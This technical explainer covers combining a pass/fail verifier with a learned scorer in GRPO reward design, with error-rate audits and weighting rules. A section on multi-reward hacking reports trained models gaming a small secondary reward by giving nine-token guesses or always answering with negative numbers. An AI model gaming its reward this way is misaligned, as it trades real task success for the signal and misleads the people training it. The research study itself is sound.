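# Combining a pass/fail verifier with a learned scorer in one reward

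## The two signals and how a model learns from them

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer gets a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-reward ones more likely. For mathematics and coding, the reward usually comes from either a verifier or a learned scorer. A verifier is a deterministic program that passes or fails an answer, for example by comparing it with an answer key. A learned scorer is a second trained model that rates the answer on a continuous scale. Each partly makes up for the other's faults, so some developers use both and need a rule for combining the pass/fail result and the score into a single reward.

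### The training loop

The policy is the model being trained. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks one round of training into four steps. First, the policy samples a group of responses to the same prompt. A program or a reward model then assigns each one a reward. Next, the algorithm rescales the rewards within the group, so that each reflects how a response compares with the others. Finally, the algorithm updates the policy's parameters to make the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely.

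This comparison within a group is the core of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, trains an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO replaces that network with the group's average reward. The original DeepSeekMath runs sampled 64 responses per question and scored them with learned reward models, not an answer checker. GRPO works the same way whatever the source of the rewards, so a designer can combine rewards from a verifier and a learned scorer.

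### What each signal measures

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a mathematics verifier that parses the final answer into a symbolic form, simplifies it and tests whether it matches the reference. A checker that only compares strings may wrongly fail a response ending in 0.5 when the reference is 1/2, an example given in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. For code, the verifier runs the program against unit tests, such as checking that a Fibonacci function returns 55 when called with 10. Proof checkers such as Lean accept a formal proof only if it establishes the formal statement, but Gupta and Joshi point out that this statement may not capture the intended problem.

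The most common learned scorer is the reward model, which developers train on pairs of responses in which one was preferred to the other. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard form, in which the probability that a judge prefers response a to response b is σ(r_a − r_b), where r is the model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 for response a gives about 88%. Because the predictions depend only on the difference between scores, adding 100 to every score leaves them unchanged, and a score of 3 is meaningless without another score to compare it with. This doesn't matter when the score is the whole reward, because subtracting the group average removes any constant. It can matter when a rule multiplies the score by the verdict, because the result then depends on where the scale's zero is.

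Other scorers learn from labels of right and wrong. An outcome reward model estimates the probability that a solution reaches the correct answer, and a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning separately. A language-model judge is a general model that a developer prompts to grade a response, perhaps against a rubric. (Gupta and Joshi file judges and process reward models under "verifiers" too. For the purpose of combining signals they belong with the learned scorers, since their outputs come from a trained model and carry a trained model's errors.)

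Suppose a policy sets up an integral correctly but drops a minus sign in the last line. The verifier fails this response just as it would fail a page of nonsense, while a good process reward model would give every step but the last a high score. Or suppose two programs pass all the Fibonacci tests, but one uses a simple loop and the other repeatedly recomputes the same values. A learned scorer might distinguish them, but the tests can't unless they also measure running time.

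### From rewards to advantages

The quantity that drives the update is the advantage, which measures how much better a response did than its group's average. For response i with reward r_i, GRPO computes

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε)

where std(r) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Every token of the response gets the same advantage, so a solution that goes wrong only at the end loses probability on its good steps as well, as Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, point out.

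A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division and keeps only

A_i = r_i − mean(r)

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed it because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong, where the standard deviation is small. They call this a question-level difficulty bias. Here are both formulas for a group of four, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail (ignoring ε):

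| Verdicts in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage with division | Advantage without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pass, 3 fails | 0.25 | 0.433 | pass +1.73, each fail −0.58 | pass +0.75, each fail −0.25 |
| 2 passes, 2 fails | 0.50 | 0.500 | pass +1, fail −1 | pass +0.5, fail −0.5 |
| 4 fails | 0 | 0 | 0 for all | 0 for all |

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that, for such pass/fail rewards, the update always points from the failed responses toward the passed ones. Its size is proportional to the standard deviation under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, and to the standard deviation squared under Dr. GRPO, which does not. So the group with one pass carries 87% of the weight of the evenly split group under GRPO, and 75% under Dr. GRPO. Whether the extra weight GRPO gives to uneven groups is a defect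 depends on what the designer wants. The paper also reports a simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, in which each policy was a single adjustable probability rather than a language model. The hardest quarter of the prompts reached a mean solve rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it.

The choice of whether to divide by the group's standard deviation matters more once the reward includes a continuous score. Take four responses with scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. After the division, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, the same as for scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Differences that may be only noise in the scorer therefore produce a full-strength update. The division can also change the direction of the expected update, which doesn't happen with pass/fail rewards. *GradAlign* (2026) gives a counterexample with three possible responses and groups of two, in which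 the division keeps only the sign of each reward gap, so the expected update no longer points along the gradient of expected reward.

Some implementations guard against this. The training recipe in *StructReward* (2026) skips any group whose standard deviation is below 0.0001 and clips advantages to the range from −3 to 3. This threshold catches groups whose rewards are effectively identical, but the group above has a standard deviation of about 0.011 and would not be skipped.

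### Uniform groups

The last row of the table is the main practical weakness of a pure verifier reward. When every response in a group gets the same verdict, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. This holds for four passes just as for four fails. If each response passes independently with probability p, a group of G responses is uniform with probability

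p^G + (1 − p)^G

For a hard prompt with p = 0.05 and the common group size G = 8, the chance that all eight responses pass is negligible. The chance that all eight fail is 0.95^8, or about 0.66, so about two groups in three are wasted. For a prompt that the policy solves half the time, all eight responses pass or all eight fail less than 1% of the time. With 64 responses per group, the chance that every response to the hard prompt fails drops to about 4%, but this requires eight times as much sampling.

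The waste is large on real problems. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that the model Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. At G = 8, 44% of groups would be uniform, and at G = 64, still 17%. The model had failed every attempt on 4.0% of the problems and solved 7.2% every time. Under the formula, groups for these problems would be uniform at any size, although 64 failures don't prove that a 65th attempt would fail too. *TSPO* (2026) also found many uniform groups when training the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on search tasks with groups of five. At least 40% of groups were all wrong throughout training. All-correct groups became more common over time, but they mostly replaced mixed groups, so the easier prompts stopped providing a signal while the model kept failing the hardest ones.

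Some methods work around this without a second signal. DAPO discards uniform groups and samples replacements, which took 3.5 times as many samples in Bay and Yearick's simulation. Singh and colleagues instead predicted each prompt's success rate and trained on prompts where it was near one half. This raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points on two small models for the same number of generated tokens. Neither method can help the policy learn from a prompt it always fails, but a learned scorer can in principle, because it can rank eight wrong answers.

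### The case for combining them

Tao and colleagues argue, roughly, that a good verifier's verdicts are trustworthy but coarse, while a learned scorer makes finer distinctions and is sometimes wrong. Answer checkers for mathematics rarely pass a wrong answer, but they fail many correct ones and give a near miss the same zero as a blank page. Reward models give credit for partial progress, but they sometimes score a wrong response above a right one. The hope is that the verifier can correct the scorer's mistakes about correctness, while the scorer can distinguish between responses that get the same verdict. Tao and colleagues also found that combining the two carelessly tends to destabilize training, so the choice of rule for combining them matters.

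The idea of combining the two signals is older than GRPO. *CodeRL* (2022) rewarded a generated program with +1.0 for passing all unit tests, −0.3 for failing any, −0.6 for a runtime error and −1.0 for failing to compile. It then weighted the update at each token by the output of a learned critic, a model trained to predict which of those four outcomes a program would get. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) called the compiler signal "too sparse" on its own. Its method, PPOCoder, added two measures of similarity to a reference program, one based on syntax and one on data flow. *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) argued that a critic might learn to distinguish programs with identical test rewards, but acknowledged that this ability was hypothetical. Masud, Wasi and colleagues' survey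 of more than fifty papers, *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), advises designers to base the reward on execution wherever tests exist and to use the other signals only to supplement it.

A finer signal isn't always worth the extra computation. Singh and colleagues tested a reward that scores each part of a solution by sampling continuations from it and counting how many reach the right answer. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it beat plain GRPO by 1.5 points at an equal number of updates. But the continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens, and the same reward finished 14.3 points behind GRPO with equal token budgets and 7.8 points behind with equal training time. These numbers don't carry over to learned scorers in general, because this reward gets its detail from extra sampling, while a reward model needs only one pass over a finished response. A combined reward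 still has to beat what the verifier alone would achieve with the same computing budget.

### Error rates and J

Verifiers make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a wrong response that passes, and a false negative is a correct response that fails. The false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that pass, and the false negative rate is the share of correct responses that fail. The Youden index, J, puts them together:

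J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

If a verifier passes 10 of 100 wrong responses and fails 20 of 100 correct ones, J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. This is also the gap in average reward between correct responses (0.8) and wrong ones (0.1). A perfect verifier has J = 1. If J is 0, the verifier passes wrong and correct responses equally often, so its verdicts carry no information about correctness, and if J is negative, it passes wrong responses more often. Gupta and Joshi show that when errors depend only on whether the response is correct, subtracting the group average removes the 0.1 that even wrong responses receive on average and leaves the true signal multiplied by J.

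All of this depends on what the designer counts as "correct". If the designer wants sound reasoning and not just the right final number, a lucky guess that passes is a false positive. J also averages over responses, so it doesn't show whether errors follow a pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that J predicts training poorly when they do, such as when the verifier passes any response containing a certain word, which a policy can learn to produce.

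False negatives also make uniform groups more common, because p in the formula above is the chance that an answer passes, not the chance that it is correct. Suppose a policy is right 30% of the time. With a perfect verifier and G = 8, about 6% of groups are uniform. If the verifier fails half of the correct answers, the pass rate drops to 15% and the share of uniform groups rises to 27%. Some of the groups in which every answer fails will contain correct answers.

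### A fail, a uniform group and a missing verdict

A reward or advantage of zero can arise in three ways, and a combined reward needs to treat them differently. The simplest is a fail, where the check finished and rejected the response. A fail is evidence about that one response, and if another response to the same prompt passed, the policy can learn from the contrast.

In a uniform group, every check also ran, and each verdict may be accurate. The group lacks only a contrast between verdicts. The designer still knows whether the group passed or failed, and a rule that includes the learned scorer can use that knowledge.

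A verdict is missing when the verifier returns neither a pass nor a fail. This can happen because the machine running the tests crashed, the equivalence check didn't finish, or the problem came without tests. A missing verdict is easy to confuse with a fail, especially for code. A program that doesn't compile has failed, and CodeRL scores it that way, because the fault lies in the response. If the test server runs out of memory, the verdict is missing, because the crash gives no information about the program. Responses that hit the length limit before reaching an answer are harder to classify. Gupta and Joshi report that penalizing them adds noise to the reward, while leaving them out of the update helps at short length limits but not at long ones. A missing verdict can also be treated as a pass. When a problem has no unit tests, PPOCoder gives +1 to any program that compiles, the same reward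 it gives for passing every test when a problem has them.

Recording a missing verdict as zero can teach the policy to avoid a correct program. For example, three responses in a group of four might pass while the test server crashes on the fourth. If the fourth is left out, the remaining rewards are all equal and the policy doesn't change. If it is recorded as a fail, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the fourth response gets an advantage of −1.73, three times the size of any other in the group.

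## Measuring the verifier and the scorer before combining them

Combining a verdict with a score requires deciding which one counts when they disagree. That choice depends on how often each is wrong, and in which direction. Ignoring the score after every fail throws away good responses if the verifier fails many correct answers, and trusting every pass rewards mistakes if it passes many wrong ones.

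### Rule checkers against a reward model

Tao and colleagues compared the two signals on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems whose answers are hard to check automatically. Three language models each answered every problem, giving 750 responses. The comparison covered three rule-based checkers, a language model trained to verify answers, and the reward model AceMath-7B-RM. A response passed the reward model if its score reached a threshold, and the team tried four thresholds. Recall is the share of correct responses that pass, or one minus the false negative rate, so J is recall minus the false positive rate.

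| Checker | Recall | False positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| math_reward (rules) | 10.1% | 0.3% | 0.10 |
| math_verify, verl version (rules) | 68.4% | 0.0% | 0.68 |
| math_verify, library version (rules) | 38.6% | 1.6% | 0.37 |
| general-verifier (language model) | 49.5% | 6.3% | 0.43 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 0.45 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 0.51 |
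| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 0.44 |

The rule checkers almost never passed a wrong answer, but some checkers' fails were much more reliable than others'. The accuracy figures imply that about 52% of the 750 responses were correct. A fail from math_reward lowers the chance that a response is correct only to 49%, so it is nearly worthless as evidence. A fail from the verl version of math_verify lowers it to 25%. Letting a fail overrule the scorer would therefore be much riskier with math_reward.

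At the lowest threshold, the reward model passed nearly all the correct responses and almost half of the wrong ones. Raising the threshold made it pass fewer wrong responses but reject more correct ones. All four settings had a much lower J than the best rule checker but a higher J than the other two, so the choice of rule checker mattered at least as much here as the choice between rules and a model.

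These recall figures are unusually low because the problems come from HardVerify-Math, a benchmark built to be hard to verify. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, picked half of its problems by hand because their answer formats tend to cause false negatives. On four common training datasets, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that more than 99% of the answers that rule checkers passed were correct. Average recall was 86%, but it fell to 78% on one of the harder datasets. Recall was lower for stronger policies, partly because they solve problems whose answers take more complicated forms.

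### Which way each kind of verifier errs

Gupta and Joshi found a rough pattern across 58 studies. Answer checkers err mostly by failing correct answers, unit tests by passing wrong programs, and language-model judges by passing wrong answers. Every part of the pattern has exceptions, and they conclude that the direction of error depends on what a check tests and who built it.

Many answer-checker errors come from formatting. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their value, such as adding a trailing period. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one of them, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. A real policy won't produce these variants as often as the test did, so the figures don't estimate error rates in training. A designer can still use them to see which checker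 faults to fix before adding a scorer to compensate.

One of the four configurations also passed wrong answers. It allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted every off-by-one answer in the test when the reference was 10,000 or more (for example, 10,001 for 10,000), and none when the reference was smaller.

The same configuration returned no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent rewrites but judged the rest correctly. A better equivalence rule would not help if the parser kept crashing. Xin therefore recommends reporting coverage, the share of responses that get a verdict, separately from the error rates. Otherwise, a checker that crashed on every wrong answer would appear to have a false positive rate of zero.

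Unit tests err the other way, passing incorrect programs, because they check only some of a program's behavior. For MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the survey reports that the original tests passed 15.3% of the base-model programs that extended tests rejected. Inspection showed that only about half of these apparent false positives were actually wrong, so a stricter checker does not replace reading some of the programs. In one exception the survey reports, language models wrote tests to repair weak suites, and 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

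One study in the survey tested a rule checker and a language-model verifier on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The rule checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, for a J of about 0.90. The language model had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, for a J of about 0.50. These results fit the pattern, but the direction can easily flip. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AceMath-7B-RM had a false positive rate of 2.0% and a false negative rate of 39.2%, almost the reverse of its behavior at threshold 1 in the table above.

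The two tests differed in several ways. El Mansouri and colleagues used grade-school problems from GSM8K and made wrong answers by changing numbers in correct ones. The resulting inconsistencies are probably easier to catch than mistakes the policy makes on its own. The pass threshold may also have differed. Both pairs of rates depend on the responses and the threshold as well as the reward model, so a designer needs to measure the rates on responses from the policy that will be trained, with the threshold that will be used.

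### Ranking and calibration

Setting a threshold discards most of the information in a scorer's output. Two other measurements use the continuous score. The first is AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance. If two correct responses score 0.9 and 0.4 and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the correct response scores higher in three of the four correct-wrong pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

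AUC depends only on order, so squaring these scores would leave it unchanged. Calibration depends on the values themselves: among responses scored 0.7, about 70% should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts responses into bins by score, typically ten, and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share correct in bin b − average score in bin b|

where n_b is the number of responses in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a scorer gives 100 responses a score of 0.9 and 60 of them are correct, then gives another 100 a score of 0.2 and 20 are correct. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. The formula needs scores that can be read as probabilities, so a designer has to convert raw reward-model scores first.

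A scorer can be good at picking the best of many attempts and still work badly as a training reward, as Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) found in *SWE-RM*. Developers often judge scorers by this simpler test, in which they generate many attempts, keep the one with the highest score, and see how often it is correct. The researchers trained scorers to read the full record of a coding agent's attempt to fix a software issue and answer YES or NO to whether it succeeded. The score is the probability of YES relative to NO. Two of these scorers, A and B, gave similar improvements when used to pick the best attempt, 4.7% and 4.5%. But training with A as the reward produced steady gains, while training with B was unstable and eventually collapsed.

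A's AUC was higher by 0.095, and its calibration error was about a third of B's. Two scorers can pick the same top response and still differ as rewards. Suppose one ranks four responses correct, wrong, correct, wrong, and another ranks them correct, wrong, wrong, correct. Both pick a correct response, but the first has an AUC of 0.75 and the second 0.5. In training, all four responses affect the policy, and the second scorer would penalize a correct one the most.

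The experiment doesn't show whether ranking or calibration made the difference, because A and B differed in both, as well as in their training data. Each learned from 20,000 attempts, but A's came from several datasets and agents, with two successes per failure, while B's came from one dataset, with four failures per success. Other results in the paper show that calibration can change a lot with little change in ranking. When Shum and colleagues changed the ratio of successes to failures from 2:1 to 1:8, ECE on one model's attempts rose from 0.080 to 0.349, while AUC fell only from 0.805 to 0.778.

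They also offer a derivation in which a perfectly calibrated score gives, on average, the same policy update as true correctness, but this is too strong because calibration is useful only in a scorer that can also rank responses. If half of all responses are correct, a scorer that gives every response 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, yet every advantage is zero.

When the score is the whole reward, GRPO's advantages don't depend on the score's zero point or scale, so calibration errors in either do no harm. Once the reward also includes a verdict, the scale matters, because a scorer that only uses the range from 0.4 to 0.6 will change the total reward much less than one that uses the range from 0 to 1, even if both rank responses identically. So AUC matters for any rule that uses the score, and calibration matters most when the rule adds raw scores to verdicts or compares raw scores with a fixed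 threshold.

AUC should be measured within each prompt, because the training algorithm compares responses to the same prompt. A scorer that only gave easier prompts higher scores could have a good AUC over the whole dataset without ranking responses to the same prompt. Tao and colleagues measured AceMath-7B-RM within each prompt, on groups from one training step. The average AUC was 0.79 and the median was 0.92, but in 13.7% of groups it was between 0.4 and 0.6, close to chance. They used the verifier's verdicts as the correct labels, so the scorer lost credit whenever it rightly gave a high score to a false negative. Their method also leaves out uniform groups, because AUC requires both passes and fails. A designer most needs the scorer in those groups, and measuring how well it ranks their responses requires labels from another source.

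### A worked audit

Suppose a designer samples one response from the current policy for each of 208 training prompts. The verifier returns a verdict on 200 of them and times out on the other eight, so coverage is 96%. A person who can't see the verdicts then labels the 200 responses by hand. Comparing labels with verdicts gives a confusion table:

| | Verifier passes | Verifier fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
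| Correct | 102 | 18 | 120 |
| Wrong | 4 | 76 | 80 |

The false negative rate is 18/120, or 15%, and the false positive rate is 4/80, or 5%. J is therefore 1 − 0.05 − 0.15 = 0.80. Its standard error combines the uncertainty of both rates:

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 80 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 120) ≈ 0.041

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, so J is probably between 0.72 and 0.88. Halving the width would take about 800 labels. The separate rates are less certain than this interval may make them seem. For four false positives in 80, the Wilson method, which suits small counts, gives a range of 2% to 12% for the true rate, which is wide if the designer plans to accept every pass without further checks.

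El Mansouri and colleagues give a more cautious formula that bounds the error in the estimate of J whatever the true rates are. With 747 correct and 747 wrong responses, the estimate is within 0.108 of J at 95% confidence. With only 80 responses in the smaller class, the margin grows to 0.33. The standard error above is more useful for planning an audit, provided the responses are independent.

The designer took only one response per prompt because verifier errors on responses to the same prompt can be correlated. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026), the correlation between errors on eight responses to the same prompt was 0.53, perhaps partly because some prompts are harder. The standard survey correction divides the sample size by 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.53, or 4.71, so eight responses to one prompt carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. If the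 200 responses had come from 25 prompts, the interval for J could have been up to twice as wide, roughly 0.63 to 0.97. Measuring the scorer's AUC within prompts, however, requires several responses to each prompt, so that part of the audit needs its own sample.

Another option is to sample by verdict, which ensures enough passes and fails to examine. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes such an audit, in which an author judged 101 accepted and 76 rejected outputs and traced no error to a faulty verifier. To estimate error rates from such a sample, the designer has to weight the counts by how often the policy passes and fails. Suppose a policy passes 10% of the time, and the designer labels 100 passes and 100 fails, finding that four of the passed outputs are wrong and 19 of the failed outputs are correct. The raw counts give a false negative rate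 of 17% and a J of 0.79. But the policy fails nine times as often as it passes, and after weighting for this, the false negative rate is 64% and J is 0.35.

The same confusion can make published figures look worse than they are. Xu and colleagues found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, but the false negative rate is the share of correct responses that were rejected. They had generated four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems, so if most of the remaining responses passed, that rate was nearer 10%.

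Language models can do much of the labelling if people check a sample. Huang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with human judgments on 1,000 examples and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Xu and colleagues counted a rejected answer as correct only when two models both labelled it correct, then reviewed 200 such cases by hand and found one mistake. Their review couldn't find correct answers that the models had missed, so a designer should also check some of the responses labelled wrong. Using models to label makes it practical to repeat the audit as training changes the policy and therefore the error rates.

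## Adding the two signals with fixed weights or offsets

The simplest way to combine a verdict with a score is to add them:

R = w × v + (1 − w) × s

The combined reward is wv + (1 − w)s, where v is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, s is the learned scorer's output, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the designer sets once for all responses. With w = 0.7, a response that passes with a score of 0.4 gets a reward of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82, and one that fails with a score of 0.9 gets 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

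Masud and colleagues found that sums with fixed weights are common in reinforcement learning for software. They advise against any sum in which a good score can make up for a failed test. Whether that can happen depends on the weight and the range of the scores.

### When every pass outranks every fail

Take a pass with score s_p and a fail with score s_f. The pass earns more when w + (1 − w) × s_p is greater than (1 − w) × s_f, which rearranges to

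s_f − s_p < w / (1 − w)

The right-hand side is the number of score points a pass is worth, which is 1 at w = 0.5, 9 at w = 0.9, and 0.11 at w = 0.1.

If scores lie between 0 and 1, a failing response can outscore a passing one by at most one point, so every pass outranks every fail when w is greater than one half. At exactly one half, a pass with a score of 0 ties with a fail with a score of 1. For scores with a range of L, w must exceed L / (1 + L), which is 0.91 for a range of 10 and 0.98 for a range of 40. Many reward models have unbounded scores. For these, no fixed w below 1 guarantees that every pass outranks every fail, because a large enough difference in score can outweigh the verifier's result.

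Rescaling the scores first solves this. Masud and colleagues recommend it, but they found that researchers rarely report whether they rescaled. The required weight w depends on the rescaling method. Setting each group's lowest score to 0 and its highest to 1 brings the threshold for w back to one half, but it stretches tiny differences over the whole range. Dividing by the group's standard deviation allows a gap of up to √(2G) between scores in a group of G responses. In a group of eight, the gap can reach 4, so w must exceed 0.8.

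Training can reinforce a failed response even when every pass earns a higher reward than every fail. Suppose w = 0.6 and a group contains one pass with a score of 0 and three fails with scores of 1, 0 and 0. The rewards are 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The first fail is above the mean, so training reinforces it. To prevent this in every group with at least one pass, w must be at least 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size, or 0.875 for a group of eight. A designer may want to reinforce near misses, but then the scorer has to distinguish them reliably from other fails.

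### Sums with a reward model

Peng and colleagues' RewardAgent is an early example of direct addition. As Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, describe it, a language model reads the prompt and decides which of two checks to run. One looks for evidence on the facts over which two responses differ. The other writes short Python scripts that test explicit constraints, such as a length limit, and returns the share that the response satisfies. (Both checks rely on a language model, so they are less dependable than an answer checker.) The reward is

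r = λ × r_RM + Σ w_i × a_i

where r_RM is a reward model's score and a_i is the result of check i. The team set λ and every w_i to 1.0, so satisfying all the constraints instead of none is worth one point of reward-model score, whatever range that score has.

Averaged over three benchmarks, the best version of this sum picked the better of two responses 72.5% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the reward model alone. When Peng and colleagues replaced the constraint scripts with a language model's direct rating, accuracy on a benchmark of such constraints fell from 75.5% to 60.4%.

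They also used a version of the sum to train a model with DPO (direct preference optimization), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses. For each prompt, they used the sum to pick the best and worst of eight responses. The resulting model scored 58.2% on the instruction-following test IFEval, compared with 52.7% for a model trained on pairs picked using the reward model alone. This is only a limited test of the sum, because DPO uses just the top and bottom responses, while GRPO uses every reward in the group.

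Tao and colleagues tried the weighted sum in GRPO with three weights on the verifier's verdict. The table shows percent accuracy for the same 4-billion-parameter base model, trained on problems with easily verified answers.

| Reward | Easy-to-verify tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Sum, w = 0.1 | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Sum, w = 0.5 | 58.7 | 61.4 |
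| Sum, w = 0.9 | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| Structured rule | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The best sum of the verifier and reward model scores beat the verifier alone by only 0.4 points on each test. The structured rule, which confines the scores for each verdict to a separate band, did much better. Part of its lead came from a second component, which gives more weight to prompts whose scores vary widely. Without that component, the rule reached 60.8 and 69.4, still ahead of every sum.

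How far this result applies to weighted sums in general depends on the scale of the scores, and the paper doesn't report whether the team rescaled them before adding. The raw scores of this reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, are not confined to the range from 0 to 1. On HardVerify-Math, about 29% of the correct responses scored between 1 and 7. In one run that used the reward model alone, the mean score rose from below 5 to above 40.

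If the sums used raw scores, a pass was worth 0.11, 1 or 9 points of reward-model score at the three weights. Differences in reward-model score could easily outweigh a pass at the first two weights, and perhaps at the third once scores had drifted upward. In that case, the ablation would mostly show that adding signals on mismatched scales works badly. If the team rescaled the scores from 0 to 1, then w = 0.9 kept every pass above every fail, and the poor result at that weight would mean that ranking passes above fails is not enough. Either way, three weights on one model are too little evidence to dismiss a carefully scaled sum.

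### Why a small weight can still dominate

The result at w = 0.9 looks odd because the sum that weights the verifier most did worse on the easy tests than either signal alone. This may be chance variation between runs, but GRPO also gives the scorer more influence than you would expect from its weight.

In a uniform group, the term w × v is the same for every response, so subtracting the group mean removes it. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the factor (1 − w) on the scores, so the update is the same whether the score has a weight of 1% or 99%. This helps when the scorer ranks eight wrong answers well, but if it ranks them badly, lowering its weight gives no protection on prompts where every response fails. Dr. GRPO skips the division and keeps the factor (1 − w), so giving the score a smaller weight does make the update smaller.

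In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show how much damage this can do. They trained two models on hard mathematics problems with a reward of 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × a second score. The second score came from a simple rule that rewarded either responses under 200 tokens or negative final answers. They measured the share of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts.

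When the models trained on correctness alone, this share was 0.48 for the smaller model and 0.63 for the larger one. With the reward for short responses, it fell to 0.20 and 0.21, and the larger model's responses shrank to nine tokens on average, barely enough to state a guess. With the reward for negative answers, the smaller model's share fell to 0.04 because it answered with a negative number almost every time, while the larger model's share was nearly unchanged at 0.62.

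Suppose all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong and one of them is short. The short one gets a reward of 0.1 and the rest get 0. After the division, the short response has an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others has −0.38. These are the same advantages they would get if the short response were the only correct one. Li and colleagues also varied the weight on negative answers from 0.1 to 0.5 for the smaller model. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly all answers negative.

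Their simulations suggest that, with the division, even a very low weight on the second reward may not be low enough. The simulated policy chooses between a genuine attempt, which passes with some probability, and a shortcut that always earns the second reward and never passes. Without the division, genuine attempts win if their chance of passing exceeds the ratio of the second reward's weight to the verifier's. For weights of 0.1 and 0.9, that means passing more than 11% of the time. With the division, when genuine attempts passed 20% of the time or less, the shortcut won even at a ratio of 0.001. This happened even when the policy started out making mostly genuine attempts.

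A learned scorer is usually a better guide than these rules, which are easy to satisfy and unrelated to correctness. If it scores wrong answers higher for sound partial reasoning, its influence on all-fail groups is what the designer wanted. If it scores them higher for length or a confident tone, the same arithmetic applies as for the rule about short responses. So a weight above one half solves the problem raised in the survey, that a score can offset a failed test, only in groups where at least one response passed.

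Fixed weights also did poorly with a process reward model. *VeriGate* (2026) added the verdict to the score of every reasoning step, on every prompt, at weights from 0 to 1. This was less effective than its main method, which uses a gate to keep the two signals apart.

### Different offsets for different outcomes

Instead of choosing a weight, a designer can add a fixed number to the score for each outcome. Shum and colleagues did this when training a coding agent to fix software issues. With s as the scorer's estimate, between 0 and 1, that the attempt succeeded, the reward is

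- 1 + s if the tests show that the agent resolved the issue
- −0.5 + s if the attempt is unfinished
- s otherwise

Resolved attempts therefore earn between 1 and 2, finished failures between 0 and 1, and unfinished attempts between −0.5 and 0.5. A resolved attempt can't earn less than any other kind, though one with a score of 0 would tie with a finished failure with a score of 1. The other two ranges overlap. An unfinished attempt outranks a finished failure whenever its score is more than 0.5 higher. Here is a group of five, with advantages that include GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which this training run also used:

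| Outcome | Score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 0.7 | 1.7 | +1.47 |
| Resolved | 0.2 | 1.2 | +0.62 |
| Finished failure | 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.10 |
| Unfinished | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.92 |
| Finished failure | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.26 |

The agent learns to avoid the last attempt more strongly than the unfinished one. This is reasonable if the scorer has correctly recognized a promising start, but harmful if the unfinished attempt only looked good. A designer who wants every finished failure to rank above every unfinished attempt needs to give unfinished attempts an offset of −1 or lower. The table also shows a finished failure with a slightly positive advantage, which can happen whenever the sum gives the verdict too little weight.

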